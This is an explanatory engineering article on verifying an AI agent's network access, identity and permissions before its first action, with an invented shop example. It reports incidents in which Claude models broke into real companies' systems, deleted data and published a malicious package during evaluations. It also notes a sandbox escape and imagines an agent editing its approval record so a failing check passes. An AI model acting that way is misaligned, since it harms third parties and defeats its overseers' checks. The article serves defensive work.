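# Verifying an AI agent's environment from inside its runtime before the first action

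## What a preflight check compares

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and call other services. An organisation that deploys an agent normally decides which network destinations it may reach, which accounts it may use, and which systems it may change and how. These decisions make up the agent's approved context. The environment where the agent's commands will run can differ from the approved context because a firewall rule is missing, an earlier job left a credential on the disk, or two systems have the same name. A preflight check compares the two before the agent's first action, using facts that software collects from inside that environment.

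Differences between the prompt and the actual environment have already caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

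### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into action. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

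The harness is the software that runs this cycle. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The harness passes the model everything it learns about its surroundings, as text, and runs or refuses every command the model requests, so it is the natural place for a check. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends the same approach for agents generally, which is to detect where the agent's account departs from the real state and verify that state with ordinary code.

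The runtime is the machine, container or process in which the agent's commands execute, with its network, files and credentials. The harness often runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that began with everything in one container. The engineers later moved the harness out, and it now calls the container like any other tool.

A preflight check consists of probes, each a harmless request or query that establishes one fact. A probe has to take the same path as the agent's commands. If the harness sends a network probe from its own machine, the result shows what the harness can reach, but the agent's commands may run under quite different rules. Some agents have more than one path. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run) covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are outside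 programs connected through a common standard, have to enforce their own limits. A probe through the shell therefore doesn't establish what those tools can reach.

### What a runtime contains

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists what a cloud-hosted agent often inherits from its runtime environment: credentials, rights to execute commands and modify files, network access, and the ability to change shared data. The paper calls this ambient authority. The agent has it whether or not the task requires it.

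The settings behind this authority come from several places, and different people may control each of them.

- Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts. They often include passwords and service addresses. A process usually inherits them from whatever program launched it, so a value someone set for another purpose can come along unnoticed.
- Configuration files determine, among other things, which cluster a command-line tool contacts and where `git push` sends its changes.
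- Mounted credentials are files that the platform places inside a container. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of servers called clusters, does this by default. According to the Kubernetes documentation, operators who do not want the token of a service account (an identity for software) to appear in the container have to opt out.
- Network rules are mostly enforced by firewalls and proxies outside the runtime, so no file inside it gives the full picture.

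Operators choose some of an agent's environment deliberately. In OpenAI's hosted environments, for example, the developer configures the packages, files and network access that the agent needs. Inherited settings are harder to check because nobody chose them for this agent. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a small case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

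Keeping credentials out of the runtime reduces this risk. In Anthropic's original one-container design, an attacker who planted instructions in the agent's input could get credentials just by convincing Claude to read its own environment. In the newer design, setup software uses a repository's token to clone the repository and connect the local copy to the remote, so the agent can push without handling the token. Other credentials stay in a vault behind a proxy. The absence of credential files in a preflight check is therefore not proof that the agent lacks access.

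### Claims, instructions, facts and authorisations

People who write prompts and approvals for agents tend to mix four kinds of statement.

- A **claim** describes the environment: "You have no internet access." It may be true or false, and the sentence itself gives no way to tell.
- An **instruction** directs the agent: "Do not access the internet." An instruction cannot be false, but an agent can fail to follow it.
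- An **observed fact** is the result of a probe: at 09:14, a connection from the runtime to a particular outside address succeeded.
- An **authorisation** is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the agent may do a certain thing to a certain system.

Much of what a harness tells a model about its environment consists of claims that may be wrong. Codex opens each conversation with a message describing file permissions and network access, then adds another giving the working directory. Bolin explains that the harness builds the permissions message from a template. The wording would stay the same even if a proxy elsewhere on the network allowed more access than the operator intended.

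In August 2026 Anthropic changed its advice to outside organisations that test its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). Evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which the post suggests may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. A model that believes the claim and then reaches a live website can reconcile the two by deciding that the website is simulated. An instruction not to use the internet is consistent with an open connection, so the model has no contradiction to explain. This explanation is plausible, but the post includes no experiment that compares the two phrasings.

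Telling an agent to stay in scope does not block its connection to other systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Researchers replayed part of the run and inserted a reminder that only the hosts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent item in its context, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

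The same analysis contains the clearest example of a model mistaking a fact for authorisation. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company in a hacking exercise and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, reasoning that the site must belong to the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

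The researchers then edited the transcript to see what would change the model's behaviour. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, with the model acting against the site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. These are replays of one model in one incident, so the percentages are not general rates. But the pattern makes sense, because the model already accepted that the company was real, and more evidence of that could not establish whether it had permission.

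*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the design rule that "authority is never inferred from text content alone". The host software checks each field of a proposed action, such as the recipient or the file path, against that field's own source of authority, and approval of one field cannot carry over to another. The same rule applies to text an agent finds in its runtime. A README file that describes a server as "staging, restart anything you like" does not by itself authorize a restart, because whoever wrote it may have had no authority over the server.

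### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a team that runs an online shop wants an agent to restart one deployment, `checkout`, in the staging cluster, a copy of the shop used for testing. (A deployment is a set of identical containers that Kubernetes keeps running.) The agent will also push configuration changes to one repository, `shop/checkout-config`. The team approves outbound access only to the model's interface and to a package mirror, an internal copy of public software packages. Outbound access here covers every destination the runtime can reach, directly or through another machine. The names and numbers in this example are invented.

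A preflight check for this agent has to answer three questions:

1. What can the runtime reach?
2. Who and what is at each end of the connection? At the near end is the principal, the user, role or service account that a system takes the agent to be. At the far end is the target.
3. What may that principal do there?

The answer to one of these cannot stand in for another, as a few ways for the example to go wrong will show.

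**The agent has the right network access but the wrong identity.** The network rules match the approval exactly, but an earlier job left a credentials file in the home directory, so the cluster identifies the agent as `release-bot`, an account used to publish new versions of the shop.

An agent can have the right identity but the wrong permissions. Suppose it connects to the staging cluster as `restart-agent`, as intended, but last week an engineer gave that account administrator rights to deal with an outage and forgot to remove them. Checking the account's name would not catch this, because a service account's level of access depends on the authorisation policy in use, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

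The account's permissions are correct because they allow only its two jobs, but the runtime's network access is too broad. The proxy lets the runtime connect to any address on the internet, so the agent can contact third-party servers without using the account.

An agent can have the approved permissions on the wrong target. For example, if someone copied the staging policy to the production cluster, along with the account and deployment names, every permission probe returns the approved answer. An agent meant to restart the staging deployment then restarts production and interrupts real customers.

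Published systems separate the questions similarly. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* treats the sandbox as the boundary that software can enforce and permissions as what the agent may do inside it without asking, and notes that the two fail independently. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) warns against conflating connectivity with authority and reports six trials on Nexilume's own platform. In each trial, the researchers withdrew an agent's permission after an authorised read, and the platform blocked the write that followed. Anthropic's August post also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a check of only what the agent could reach would have passed.

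### The approved-context record

An approval usually starts as a sentence or two in a ticket. The one for the shop's agent might read, "May restart checkout in staging and push to the config repo. Network: model and package mirror only." A program cannot compare a machine with that text, so the approved-context record states the same decision as exact values.

Writing the values down shows that two destinations were missing. An agent that could reach only the model and the mirror could do neither of its jobs, because it also needs to reach the cluster and the repository's server. The record therefore lists all four destinations. The identifiers below are shortened.

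| Field | Expected value | Forbidden values | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access | `model-api.example.net`, `packages.example.net`, `k8s-staging.example.net`, `git.example.net`, port 443 only | Everything else, in particular `k8s-prod.example.net` and all public addresses | Network team's approved rules |
| Cloud account | `111122223333` | `444455556666` (production) | Finance and platform teams' account list |
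| Cloud principal | Role ID `AROAEXAMPLE01` (`restart-agent`) | Any person's account, any other role | Identity team's register |
| Cluster | UID `7c1f0e52` (`staging`) | UID `e94b7d30` (`production`) | Platform team's inventory |
| Cluster principal | Service account UID `51ad09c3` (`restart-agent`) | `default`, `release-bot` | Platform team's inventory |
| Deployment | UID `b2066f18` (`checkout`) | Any other deployment | Shop team, confirmed at approval |
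| Repository | ID `48213377` (`shop/checkout-config`) | ID `48213102` (`shop/checkout-config-prod`) | Git server's administrator |
| Cluster permissions | `get` and `patch` on the one deployment | Deleting deployments, reading secrets, changing roles | Signed approval |
| Repository permissions | Read and push on the one repository | Administering it, writing to `platform/agent-approvals` | Signed approval |
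| Version and expiry | Version 4, valid to 31 December 2026 | Any earlier version | Approval system |

The permission fields refer to effective permissions, meaning everything the agent's credentials allow after all policies apply, even if the task needs less. The approver should look at them closely. The agent needs `patch` because Kubernetes restarts a deployment by changing a value in its definition, but the same permission would let the agent change which software the deployment runs, which the sentence in the ticket did not indicate.

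A field such as the cluster doesn't strictly need a forbidden column, since any value other than the expected one is wrong. Naming the production cluster there is still useful, because the check can then raise a more urgent alert for production than for a typo. The column matters more for network access and permissions. No program can try every address on the internet, so the check needs a sample of things that should fail. A probe that must fail if the environment is as approved is a negative control, and one that must succeed is a positive control.

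Checklists for agent environments can easily omit negative controls. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a method for turning ordinary software into practice environments for agents, has an eleven-item checklist that every environment must pass. The items include writable output folders, valid data files, no leftover results from earlier runs, and a working outbound connection if the task requires one. The list is useful for checking whether an agent can do its task, but an environment with unrestricted internet access would pass every item.

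The last column of the record guards against a circular check. A team may fill in the cluster's identifier by querying it from the agent's own runtime. If the runtime is already mistakenly pointing at production, the record will list production as the expected value, and every later check will pass. The expected values need to come from whoever runs the system in question.

#### Why names are not enough

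A stable identifier is assigned by the system, survives renaming, and is not reused. Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* explains that every object created over a cluster's lifetime has a distinct UID. If someone deletes a deployment called `checkout` and creates another with the same name, the new one has a different UID. OpenTelemetry's *Kubernetes*, part of a standard for monitoring data, adds that UIDs from different clusters are extremely unlikely to match. The UID of an object that every cluster contains can therefore identify the cluster, and the record uses the UID of the `kube-system` namespace.

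Some release tools delete and recreate a deployment as part of normal work, so a check that compares stable identifiers would report a difference each time although nothing is wrong. A team with such a tool could record the UID of the surrounding namespace and identify the deployment by name within it. The approver should know that this check is weaker.

#### Where to keep the record

The agent must not be able to edit the record, since an agent that can edit it can make any environment match. Even without bad intent, an agent told to get a failing job working might well change the expected cluster ID to the observed one and report the problem fixed. In the example, the record is stored in `platform/agent-approvals`, and the harness reads an approved version at the start of each run. The agent's credentials don't allow it to write there, and the record lists that write access as a forbidden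 permission. A settings file in the agent's working copy would be a poor place for the record, because one run could alter what the next run checks.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a written contract for agent behaviour, and some of its rules for maintaining it also suit this record. The contract's author cannot set its status to approved, which requires a review. Each rule in the contract keeps its identifier even after the rule is retired, so old logs that mention it still make sense.

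### Match, mismatch and unknown

Comparing one observed fact with one field of the record can produce a match, a mismatch, or an unknown result. The result is a match if the fact agrees with the record and a mismatch if it contradicts the record. It is unknown if the probe can't establish either, for example because it timed out, the tool it needed was missing, or the service refused the request.

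Code can easily report an unknown result as a negative one. A function that looks for production credentials may return an empty list both when there are none and when it lacks permission to open the folder. In Song's examples from business systems, an agent assumes zero capacity because a facility's database timed out, or reports "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring data. Song proposes labeling each piece of evidence as resolved, as an empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), as a lookup error, or as stale.

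Song has the contract specify whether an empty match counts as a verified negative, depending on how much the source covers. If the shop's check searches only the home directory for production credentials and finds none, there could still be credentials in the environment variables or mounted files.

A harness that fails closed starts the agent only if every required field matches, so a mismatch and an unknown result both stop the run. It should still report them separately, because a mismatch requires correcting the environment or the approval, while an unknown result more often requires repairing the probe or running it again.

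### Why the check comes before the first action

A tutorial on the programming site Baeldung builds a small preflight check for a coding agent. Before any agent starts, a short program confirms that the working copy is on the expected branch and has no unfinished changes, and that the build tool is available. According to the tutorial, the check stops a run that was bound to fail in ten seconds, rather than letting it fail after forty minutes and leave a partial change to undo.

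The reasons to check before the first action are stronger for network access, identities and permissions. Some first actions can't be undone, such as a push that other people have already copied or a restart that interrupts customers in the middle of a payment. Also, once the agent has edited configuration files and logged in to services, a check can no longer distinguish the original environment from the agent's changes. In its August guidance, Anthropic asks evaluators to verify the sandbox's network configuration before every evaluation, after finding that it had been relying largely on that configuration as its only layer of defence.

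Baeldung's check is a useful example, but it has some gaps that matter more here than in a tutorial. It compares the branch name but doesn't check which repository it is in, so it would pass in any clean repository with a branch of that name. It has exit codes for a pass, a broken rule and a usage error, but none for a result it could not determine. It also depends on the coordinating agent following an instruction to run it first. A harness can avoid that dependence by running the check itself before it sends the model anything.

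According to the tutorial, this check has one further limitation. The tutorial's other checks come with stored examples of good and bad input, but this one reads the live environment, so the only way to see it fail is to break the environment by hand. The shop's team would have to test its own check the same way, for instance by giving a spare runtime the address of a second test cluster and confirming that the agent does not start.

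## Testing outbound access

Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by Claude models on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompts all included a statement that the model had no internet access, but no list of the systems in scope. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the environments, and a misconfiguration in each one left a path to the internet open.

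| Model | Open path | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Through other machines in the exercise | Lost contact with its target, failed to abort the task, then entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its container | Took a real company with a nearly identical name for the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
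| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials that it found in the task | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | Through the target machines, which had unrestricted access | Lost its target to an automatic shutdown, broke into one company's systems, and stopped when it recognised the company as real |

Neither company knew about the open access until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic says one measure that would have helped was carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations began. One attempt to load an outside page from the Opus 4.7 container would have exposed the fault. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, there was also plenty of time to act on it, since the model took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company.

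The same attempt from the research model's runtime would probably have failed, because its traffic left through the target machines. It would probably have failed in the Mythos 5 case too, unless the tester had first found and used the credentials. A team that ran only this probe would have caught one of the four incidents.

Finding outbound access afterwards takes much more work than testing for it before the first action. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and its first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

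Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular gave one of Meta's models access to the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google has confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to a September 2026 article in The Indian Express.

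METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents independently but does not appear to have published any findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published in October, is separate work based only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

### What to probe at each layer

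When a program opens `https://pypi.org`, the runtime first gets the numeric address for that name from a name server, a step called name resolution or DNS. It then connects to that address over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. The two ends set up encryption with TLS, and the server presents a certificate, a signed statement of the domain names the server may use. The program then sends its request in HTTP.

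When one stage of an outbound connection fails, the later stages don't run and remain untested. A runtime without a working name server fails every probe that uses a name, but may still connect to a numeric address. The check therefore has to test each stage separately and record the reason for each failure. The command-line tool `curl` helps because it returns a different exit status for a name that did not resolve (6), a connection that failed (7), a timeout (28) and a certificate it could not trust (60).

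Most of the probes in the table go to a test endpoint, a server on the public internet that is not on the approved list. The operator runs this server and can read its logs. These probes are negative controls, so if one succeeds, the runtime has access it should not have.

| Layer | Probe | Refusal | Timeout | Intercepted certificate or other substitute answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
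| Name resolution | Look up a never-used name under the test endpoint's domain | "No such name" can come from a local resolver or from the operator's own name server, in which case the query got out | No answer came back, though the query may have left | A private address in the reply: the resolver rewrites outside names | Outside names resolve, and lookups can carry data out |
| TCP | Connect to the endpoint's numeric address on two ports where it listens | Usually a firewall; if the endpoint refused, traffic gets out | A firewall dropped the packets, or the endpoint is down | Not visible at this stage: a proxy can accept the connection itself | Something accepted the connection, not necessarily the endpoint |
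| TLS | Compare the endpoint's certificate with a recorded copy | A filter probably read the requested name and closed the connection | As for TCP | A proxy decrypts the traffic and may still forward it | The runtime reached the endpoint |
| HTTP | Request a page that contains a known value | Status 403 or 407, usually from a proxy, sometimes from the server | The request or the reply was lost | A block page, sometimes with the normal status 200 | The known value came back, so web access is open |
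| Proxy | Repeat with the configured proxy, then with proxy settings ignored | The proxy denies this destination | The proxy is down or out of reach | As for TLS | The proxy forwards to unapproved places, or programs can bypass it |
| IPv6 | Repeat the TCP and TLS probes with an IPv6 address | "Network unreachable": the runtime has no IPv6 route | As for TCP | As for TLS | IPv6 is open, whatever the IPv4 probes found |
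| UDP | Send a value to a UDP service on the endpoint | "Port unreachable": the packet may have arrived | Uninformative without the endpoint's log | On port 53, a local resolver may answer instead | UDP traffic gets out and back |
| Cloud metadata address | Request the machine's ID, never its credentials | Status 401 or 403: the service is within reach | Blocked, absent, or too many network hops away | The platform runs a restricted substitute at the address | The runtime can query the service and perhaps obtain credentials |
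| Package mirror | Request a harmless public package that nobody approved, then try to upload a test package | The mirror holds only approved packages and takes no uploads | The mirror is down | An internal certificate is normal here if the record lists it | The mirror fetches from the internet on demand, or accepts uploads |
| Second hop | Repeat the probes from each machine the agent may use | As in the rows above | As in the rows above | As in the rows above | The agent can reach the endpoint through that machine |

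A "connection refused" error often means that the request reached a machine with no program listening on that port, though it is easily mistaken for a firewall block. If the test endpoint sent the refusal, traffic can cross the runtime's boundary in both directions.

An agent can also misread an unfamiliar certificate issuer. Many companies send encrypted traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again under the company's own certificate. An unfamiliar issuer therefore shows at most that a proxy is on the path, and the request may still have reached the internet. There may also be no proxy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 failed to recognise genuine certificate authorities and took this as a sign of a simulation. Code that compares the certificate with a recorded copy doesn't depend on the agent recognising the issuer.

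When a program uses a proxy, the proxy normally looks up the destination's name, so web requests can succeed even if every name lookup from the runtime fails. Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. A program that doesn't read those variables tries to connect directly, and if the firewall permits that, the proxy's rules apply only to the programs that use it.

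IPv6 and UDP need separate probes because firewall rules often miss them. The traditional Linux firewall tools keep separate rule lists for IPv4 and IPv6, and an administrator can fill in one and forget the other. The newest version of HTTP runs over UDP, so a rule that blocks only TCP on port 443 can still leave web access open. UDP has no connection setup, so a probe may get no reply even when its packets arrive.

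The large cloud providers run an information service for each virtual machine at the address 169.254.169.254. Requests to it don't pass through the internet gateway, so a runtime with no internet access may still reach it, and it can supply the machine's own credentials. On Amazon's cloud, operators can require callers to obtain a session token first. A request without a token then gets status 401, which still shows that the service is reachable. Amazon also lets operators limit how many network hops the token reply may travel, so a token request from a container can time out even when the same request from its host machine would succeed.

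An approved package mirror may give an agent indirect access to the public registry. Some mirrors hold a fixed set of packages, while others fetch whatever a client requests from that registry. Upload access matters too, since Mythos 5 did its damage by publishing a package. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate host name, so an allow-list can permit downloads without permitting uploads. The JavaScript registry npm uses one host for both, so a proxy that filters only by host name can't block uploads without also blocking downloads.

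### Access through another machine

Outbound access has to include what the runtime can reach through another machine, as two of the four incidents show. The research model was supposed to reach only its targets, through a gateway, but those targets could reach the whole internet. It later turned out that the early version of Opus 4.6 had found the same path.

The obvious remedy is to run the negative controls from every machine where the agent can execute commands. Some second hops are harder to spot because the agent never logs in to the machine involved. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 136 tasks in which agents configure software for deployment. The agents work on an internal network, and a logged proxy lets them reach only registries for container images, operating-system packages and language packages. An audit nevertheless found that an early configuration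 had exposed the grader's Docker socket, which controls the software that runs containers, to agent-side processes. A process that can write to this socket can usually start a new container with different network settings, so the researchers replaced the configuration.

In FDE-Bench, agents write build files, and a separate grader builds them afterwards. Ding and colleagues disclose that the grader's builds had unrestricted outbound access. Build files contain commands, so a command that an agent wrote could run later with network access that the agent's own sandbox denied. The same can happen with an agent that only pushes to a repository, if each push starts an automated job on a server with internet access.

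A credential can also give an agent outbound access, as it did for Mythos 5. Network probes without that credential will fail, and the runtime will appear isolated. An operator can trust the result only after someone has searched the task files and the runtime for proxy passwords, remote-login keys and other credentials, and repeated the probes with each one. FDE-Bench avoids the problem by including no real credentials or outside services.

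### Controls and the test endpoint

A failed request to a blocked destination (the negative control) is weak evidence of a restriction unless a similar request to an allowed destination (the positive control) succeeds. A runtime whose network is down passes every negative control, as does one without `curl` if the script treats any error as proof that there is no access. The two controls should use the same tool, protocol and time limit, and differ only in destination. If all approved destinations go through a proxy, for example, reaching them doesn't show that a direct probe works, so the team needs an internal server that it can reach directly.

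Ding and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide whether a benchmark task is fit for release. A reference solution has to pass the task's checks, and three deliberately worthless submissions, including the untouched starting folder, have to fail them. A submission that crashes counts as an error, never as a pass. A network check should treat a crashed probe the same way.

Even a well-chosen probe reports only what the runtime saw. To compare both ends, the harness generates a random value for each probe, includes it in the request, and afterwards reads the test endpoint's log over a separate connection. The following command sends one such value, `q7x2m9`, to an invented endpoint:

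```
curl -sS --max-time 5 --noproxy '*' \
  --resolve 'canary.example.org:443:[2001:db8::10]' \
  https://canary.example.org/q7x2m9
```

The connection probe ignores any proxy settings, uses an IPv6 address to skip the name lookup, and gives up after five seconds. A DNS probe looks up a name containing a value that nobody has used before, as in `q7x2m9.canary.example.org`, so a cache can't supply the answer. The operator's own name server logs the lookup.

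| Result in the runtime | Value in the endpoint's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | The runtime can reach the endpoint: mismatch |
| Success | No | Something else answered, such as a proxy or a simulated server: unknown |
| Failure | Yes | Traffic leaves and the reply doesn't return, so data can still get out: mismatch |
| Failure | No | The expected result, if the endpoint was working |

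The third row is the case a check from inside the runtime would miss. The last row needs a further control, because a dead endpoint also logs nothing. The harness should send another random value at about the same time from a machine that certainly has internet access, and confirm that it appears in the log.

A timeout alone is an unknown result, because the endpoint may be slow or down. If the endpoint logged the harness's request but none from the runtime, the timeout counts as the failure that the negative control required. All of this assumes that the runtime does not falsify the results.

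### What successes and failures prove

One logged success proves that the runtime could reach that destination by that route at that moment, but no finite number of failures proves that the runtime is isolated.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all addresses is open and the check tries *n* addresses at random. The chance that every probe fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one address in a thousand is open, 1,000 probes miss all of them 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that to 5%. Even then, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than one address in a thousand is open, which in IPv4 could still be about 4.3 million addresses. The calculation also ignores ports, protocols, IPv6 and second hops.

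Random addresses are a poor choice for probes because network faults tend to take a few familiar forms: nobody applied the firewall rules, so everything is open; the rules cover only IPv4; the proxy's allow-list is too broad; or a neighbouring machine has different rules. One probe aimed at each of these faults will find more than thousands of random ones. Targeted probes are likely to miss a single forgotten exception, such as the address of a former supplier, so someone also has to read the firewall's configuration, which lists the rules for every destination. The probes are still needed to test whether those rules are in force.

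A preflight probe also can't find a path that doesn't exist yet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which the path was already open. A network check before the OpenAI run would presumably have passed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FDE-Bench, whose isolation guards against accidental and opportunistic access. They do not claim it would withstand a hostile model attacking the operating system.

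McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, advises readers to assume that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until there is proof that it is contained. That is the right starting assumption, but probes alone can't prove containment. A claim that the agent is isolated has to rest on rules that deny all traffic except to approved destinations, and probes can then show that those rules are not working.

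### Settings that mislead the check

Network rules sometimes take effect after the container has started. In Kubernetes, operators can restrict traffic with a network policy, which separate network software enforces. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a container may start unprotected if that software has not finished processing a new policy, and a policy has no effect if the software doesn't support policies. Delays can also make approved destinations unreachable for the first few seconds.

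A single probe at the start tests outbound access at only one moment. FDE-Bench has the same problem with its deployment checks, so it counts a condition as met only if it holds throughout a window of time. A harness could likewise repeat its controls for a minute and start the agent only if every result was as expected. If a probe that should be blocked gets through early on, the run should stop even if all later probes fail, because a connection that a process opened before the network policy took effect may stay open. Applying the policy before creating the container is safer still.

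A "no network" mode may block connections but still resolve outside names. Docker's internal networks, for example, let containers connect to one another but not to the outside. Docker also runs a name server for those containers, and on some hosts it used to forward their lookups through the host's own connection, a flaw (CVE-2024-29018) that its maintainers fixed in 2024. A program in such a container could exchange data with anyone who runs a name server by putting text in the names it looks up and reading text from the replies. Every TCP probe would fail, so only the DNS probe with a random value would reveal this.

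Some environment variables indicate that the network is off but don't block access. Codex sets `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED=1` for commands that it runs without network access, which lets a test suite skip tests that would fail. Setting the variable in an ordinary terminal leaves the network working. The check should therefore record the variable as a claim about the environment and still test the connection.

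A proxy variable can be more misleading because it changes the probe's result. Some operators point `HTTPS_PROXY` at an address where nothing listens, to keep programs offline. An ordinary `curl` command reads the variable and fails, but a program that ignores it may still connect. The `--noproxy` option in the command shown earlier avoids this problem by making `curl` bypass the proxy.

### Fictional names that exist outside

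In the Opus 4.7 incident, the name Irregular chose for the fictional company matched a working domain. If Irregular had chosen a name that nobody could register, the model would have had no real domain with that name to find.

In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, reserved the endings `.test`, `.example`, `.invalid` and `.localhost`. It also reserved `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org`, but these lead to a real web page, so `.test` suits a fictional target better. Three IPv4 blocks (192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24) and the IPv6 block 2001:db8::/32 are reserved for addresses in written material, and networks should not carry traffic for them across the public internet. Machines that have to work inside an exercise normally use private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, though a private address can still match a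 machine on the operator's internal network.

The drawback is that a company at `acme.test` is plainly made up, and Anthropic explains that cybersecurity exercises commonly include realistic details to measure what models can do in real settings. An evaluator who needs a convincing `.com` address can register the domain and point it at the test endpoint. Any lookup that escapes the exercise then appears in the evaluator's log, and any attack reaches the evaluator's own server.

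A program can extract every domain and public address from the task files and look them up from an outside machine. If any of them belongs to a third party, the exercise should not start. The check has to be repeated before each run because someone may register an unclaimed domain at any time.

In the Mythos 5 exercise, a document included instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended the missing package to be the way in. The model could register the name itself, since anyone can claim an unused name on a public registry. The evaluator could have prevented this by registering the name first or having the document refer to a private registry.

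### The shop's agent

The shop's team has approved four destinations for the agent that restarts `checkout` in staging. At 09:14 the harness starts the runtime and runs its controls for one minute before sending anything to the model. The test endpoint is `canary.example.org`, and the harness has confirmed from another machine that it works.

| Control | Expected | Result | Log at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
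| Four approved destinations, port 443 | Success | Success, with the recorded certificates | Not needed |
| `k8s-prod.example.net`, port 443 | Failure | Timeout | No connection |
| Test endpoint, by name | Failure | Name did not resolve | No lookup |
| Test endpoint, by IPv4 address | Failure | Timeout | No connection |
| Test endpoint, by IPv6 address | Failure | **Success** | Value received |
| Test endpoint, over UDP | Failure | No reply | Nothing received |
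| Cloud metadata address | Failure | Timeout | None available |
| Unapproved package from the mirror | Failure | "Not found" | Not needed |
| Upload to the mirror | Failure | Refused | Not needed |
| Test endpoint, from a staging container | Failure | **Success** | Value received |

The IPv6 result is a mismatch, so the agent does not start. A check that used only hostnames and IPv4 addresses would have passed this runtime.

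The last row covers network access the agent could gain through `checkout`. The agent can't log in to any container in the staging cluster, but its `patch` permission would let it replace the software in `checkout`, and the replacement would have whatever network access the cluster gives to `checkout`. To test that access, the platform team started a short-lived container with the same labels as `checkout`, so that the same rules applied, and reached the test endpoint from it. The record forbids access to all public addresses, even through another machine, so this is a second mismatch.

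The metadata result is unknown because the team has no log for that address, and a timeout could mean either that the service is off or that its reply cannot cross the container's extra network hop. The platform team checks the virtual machine's settings with the cloud provider and finds that the service is off.

The network team then adds the missing IPv6 rules, and the platform team restricts the `checkout` containers to services inside staging. The harness reruns the full set of tests in a new runtime, including the positive controls, because a new rule can easily block something the agent needs. Every result is now as expected, so the harness records a match for outbound access and lists the routes it tested.

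### What Anthropic requires of outside evaluators

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally. These practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may permit only one outside connection, to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface must stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

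Before the first run, evaluators should have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A human must supervise this test closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm before the first run that the exercise is solvable. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and two of the four models looked elsewhere after losing their targets.

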